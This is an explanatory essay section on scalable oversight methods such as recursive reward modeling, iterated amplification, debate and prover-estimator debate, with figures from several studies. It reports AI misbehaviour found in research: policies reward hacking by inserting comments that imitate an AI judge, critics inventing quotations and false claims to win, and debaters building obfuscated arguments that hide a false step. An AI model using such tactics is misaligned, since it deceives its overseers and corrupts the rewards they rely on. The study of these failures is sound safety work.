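Prediction saves far more labour than assistance here, but a developer can combine them by making the audit an AI-assisted review and training the predictor on its outcomes. The company's 5,000 hours would then cover 4,500 reviews instead of 1,000, after subtracting the time to train the test writer. The extra reviews would roughly halve the statistical uncertainty in the measured pass rate. They would help the predictor less, since the formula that Aouad and colleagues fitted implies that the highest quality the policy can reach would rise by only about 10%.

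Assistance does not shorten the time a reviewer must wait for a test to finish. A month-long test of the database takes a month however many assistants the reviewer has. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, prediction replaced most of the experiments, but the remaining ones took as long as before.

The combination also makes audits less independent. Leike and colleagues point out that the systems at different levels could share parameters, or even be copies of one model. In that case, the test writer may overlook the same weaknesses that the argument writer does.

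### Does AI help make judging more accurate?

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI systems, notes that the benefits of human-AI collaboration have varied greatly with the task.

One test resembles the second level of the database example. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes work at OpenAI in which people inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers to coding questions and trained a critic model to point them out. The critic missed significantly fewer of these bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers then asked people to tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. People with the critic's help did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

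In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested several levels of judgment. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice exam questions, 64 in each of five subjects. Some participants answered directly. Others saw two people's answers and wrote a critique before choosing their own answer. A third group also saw two such critiques. The last column shows a majority vote of five direct answers, which takes about as much work as the third group's method.

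| Subject | Direct answer | After two answers | After two critiques | Vote of five direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose at each level, usually without more time per person. But much of the gain came from the extra work, since the third group beat the vote by only 1.6 to 8.8 points, or one to six questions out of 64.

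The researchers then had people judge an AI's answers to harder mathematics questions. People alone were right 43.8% of the time, and the AI, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, was right 63.3% of the time. People who read two of the AI's answers reached 68.8%, and those who also read its critiques reached 70.3%. With one more level of recursion, accuracy fell to 65.6%. These results are encouraging for the first levels of recursion, because people were more accurate than the AI they were judging. However, the experiment only covered exam questions that take about 20 minutes, and nobody trained a model on the judgments.

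### How errors build up

Suppose there are five levels, and the judgment at each level is right 95% of the time when the help from the level below is sound. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

| Agreement at each level | All right after two levels | All right after five levels |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% |
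| 85% | 72% | 44% |

A verdict predictor adds another step where errors can enter. If two levels of assisted review are each correct 95% of the time, and the predictor agrees with the final result 95% of the time, the chance that all three steps go right is about 86%, assuming their errors are independent.

The levels' errors are probably not independent, because they may share a base model, training data and reviewers, and so would tend to fail on the same cases. That overlap alone would not lower the share of cases that all five levels get right. If each level has a 5% error rate, that share is between 75%, when no two levels err on the same case, and 95%, when all five err on the same cases.

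The greater danger is that the 5% disagreement rate could rise once each system trains against the reward model that judges it. If agreement fell to 85% at each of five levels, overall agreement would fall to 44%, assuming independent errors.

A judge may also fail to correct bad help. In another of Wen, Lou and colleagues' experiments, AI models judged AI answers to questions they often got wrong. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly 98.4% of the time when it saw two correct answers, 55.5% when one was right and one was wrong, and 1.1% when both were wrong. When the answers agreed, this judge mostly repeated them.

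Adding levels can still be worthwhile if it makes each step easier. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies a chain in which a trusted AI helps align a somewhat stronger one, which then helps align the next. It chooses the number of steps that maximizes the product of their success probabilities. If a single large step succeeds 60% of the time, two smaller steps that each succeed 80% of the time give 64%, and four at 88% each give about 60%.

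Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether errors accumulate. They suggest that training could dampen the errors, for instance with ensembles or with agents that look for mistakes. If developers could put a bound on how much errors accumulate, they could argue by induction, from one level to the next, that every level is aligned.

A developer can check the whole chain more directly with an audit. If reviewers examine 100 answers without AI help and reach the same conclusion as the chain on 77, the true agreement rate is probably between 69% and 85%. The audit takes 500 hours and requires no assumption about how the errors are related. It does require assuming that unaided reviewers are more accurate than the chain, which becomes less plausible as the work gets harder.

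### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modeling is one form of iterated amplification, a broader method that *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced. A person receives a question, breaks it into smaller questions, gives those to copies of an AI model, and combines their answers. The person and the copies together should do better than the model alone. Researchers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one go, which they call distillation. The improved model helps the person answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name "imitative amplification" for the version in which the model learns to imitate the combined answers.

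Ought, which worked on both predicting slow judgments and iterated amplification, describes distillation as training a fast system to predict increasingly amplified human judgments. In the early rounds, when the AI adds little, this is similar to predicting slow judgments. In later rounds, the target in iterated amplification improves along with the model, while a verdict predictor keeps the same target, such as the two-day review.

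Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei also use a predictor to save human work. A second model learns to imitate how a person splits questions and combines answers, then produces most of the training data. It has to keep learning from the person because the answers it receives from the main model change as that model improves. A verdict predictor needs recalibration for the same reason. Their predictor's task is easier, though, because it predicts single steps rather than the result of an entire review.

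In experiments on five artificial problems, such as finding distances in a network of 64 points, the amplification method needed tens of thousands of example steps, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the person, so the experiments don't show whether people can usefully split up real problems such as the database argument.

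### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate is another way to get a thorough judgment quickly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the database case, one system would defend the argument and the other would object that the fifth step fails when two saves begin together. The judge would have to check only that objection, and might reach the conclusion of the two-day review in ten minutes.

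Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe tests of debate in which people argued about physics problems before judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault.

In the simplest version, a debater defends a false claim F by picking a statement A with a 50% chance of being true and asserting both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true cannot tell which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, which gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false.

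If the judge checks ten of the 1,024 steps at random, they have a 1% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise, they see ten true steps, just as they would if all 1,024 were true. The honest debater can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest opponent of a sound argument can say the same. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive many flawed steps.

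Barnes explains in the comments that iterated amplification has a similar problem. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the combined answer may look sound unless someone checks every part. Recursive reward modeling can fail in the same way when reviewers divide up an evaluation.

A slow review can do better than a short debate here. At ten minutes per step, checking all 1,024 steps takes about 171 hours, or a month of one person's work, and would find the false one if each check is reliable. Reviewers can also test the conclusion without finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time, but a standard test quickly proves that it isn't prime. Similarly, a reviewer could run the database under heavy load for a month and watch for lost records.

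Neither approach works for every argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version that people can check is too long to write out. If no experiment can settle the matter either, the predicted verdict gives a developer no information that the review couldn't. Suppose reviewers cannot tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one. A perfect predictor then gives both the same score, which is 1 if reviewers pass everything they cannot refute, 0 if they fail everything they cannot fully check, and 0.6 if 60% of such arguments pass on average. Training on these scores therefore doesn't favour the sound argument.

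A predictor might still recognise the unsound argument because it resembles others that reviewers have refuted, but audits would train the predictor to stop making that distinction. Failing whatever reviewers cannot check is the safest of the three rules, since neither kind of argument then earns a reward.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only states probabilities.

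1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states how likely a "yes" is.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims that together should settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

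In the last round, the prover receives

s × (h − p)

where *p* is the estimator's probability, *h* is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, and *s* is +1 for a bet that *p* is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work in a similar way, but they compare *p* with the value implied by the estimator's next set of probabilities.

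Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator can predict that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that 90% is too low for one subclaim, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator's probabilities imply that the overall claim is false, so it can reject the argument without locating the error.

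The same move would defeat some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true, a dishonest estimator can still say that one is false and give each a 0.9 chance of being true. Each probability is then off by only 0.1, but together they reverse the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. If the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some small constant ρ. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. They give the more stable example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Its ρ is 4, because the claim fails only if a quarter of the supporting studies turn out to be wrong.

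Stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that an honest prover can win back early losses. With *d* rounds of splitting, its guaranteed average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), or 1/256 when ρ is 4 and there are three rounds. The estimator must keep its errors below a margin of that size. The bound on its computation grows with the inverse square of the margin and exponentially with the number of subclaims per round.

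The guarantee for correct answers needs several assumptions:

- The prover can answer every subclaim correctly in nearly all cases.
- It can find at least one stable way to split the problem.
- People's judgments of the final subclaims are right.

Training must also reach the equilibrium the theory describes. Without stability, an honest estimator still wins on average against false arguments, so the method loses some correct answers to keep out wrong ones. The results are proofs. An earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects with a new definition of stability.

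The estimator resembles a verdict predictor because it forecasts the conclusion that careful judgment would eventually reach about each part of an argument. It also faces an opponent that is rewarded for finding forecasts that err in a predictable direction. A developer could audit a verdict predictor in a similar way, by rewarding a separate model for naming answers that the predictor has overrated and using slow reviews to check whether that model was right.

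### Debate during training

Debate can also improve the immediate score, so a developer depends less on slow verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge supplies the reward. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout and solved only about two-thirds of the problems by itself.

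In the ordinary version, the judge read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The researchers sampled the judge eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. In the debate version, a critic first wrote an objection of limited length, and the judge read both. If the solution earned 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. One model played both parts and learned from both rewards. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, where they trained the model on those answers directly.

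| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and the correct answers. The results after accuracy peaked matter more for training on predicted verdicts. With the judge alone, reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's decisions became less reliable. The policy learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method whose accuracy doesn't decline afterwards is valuable.

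In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, the critic learned to complain about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution had misread the problem. Letting the policy reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues also report that in a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy was higher but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

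Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep working as models improve than regularly updating the reward model, because the policy's own abilities help the judge, but they did not compare the two in training. The model also learned more slowly with debate, since only half of each batch trained its solutions and the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate. Mathematics may also be a favourable case because each problem has one correct answer, whereas a persuasive objection to a database argument can be harder to dismiss.

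The methods could be combined. A critic could write an objection to each database argument before the verdict predictor scores it, and reviewers could check whether the scores remain accurate by slowly reviewing a random sample. The critic would be rewarded for lowering the predicted verdict even if its objection was unsound, so reviewers would also have to check a sample of the objections.
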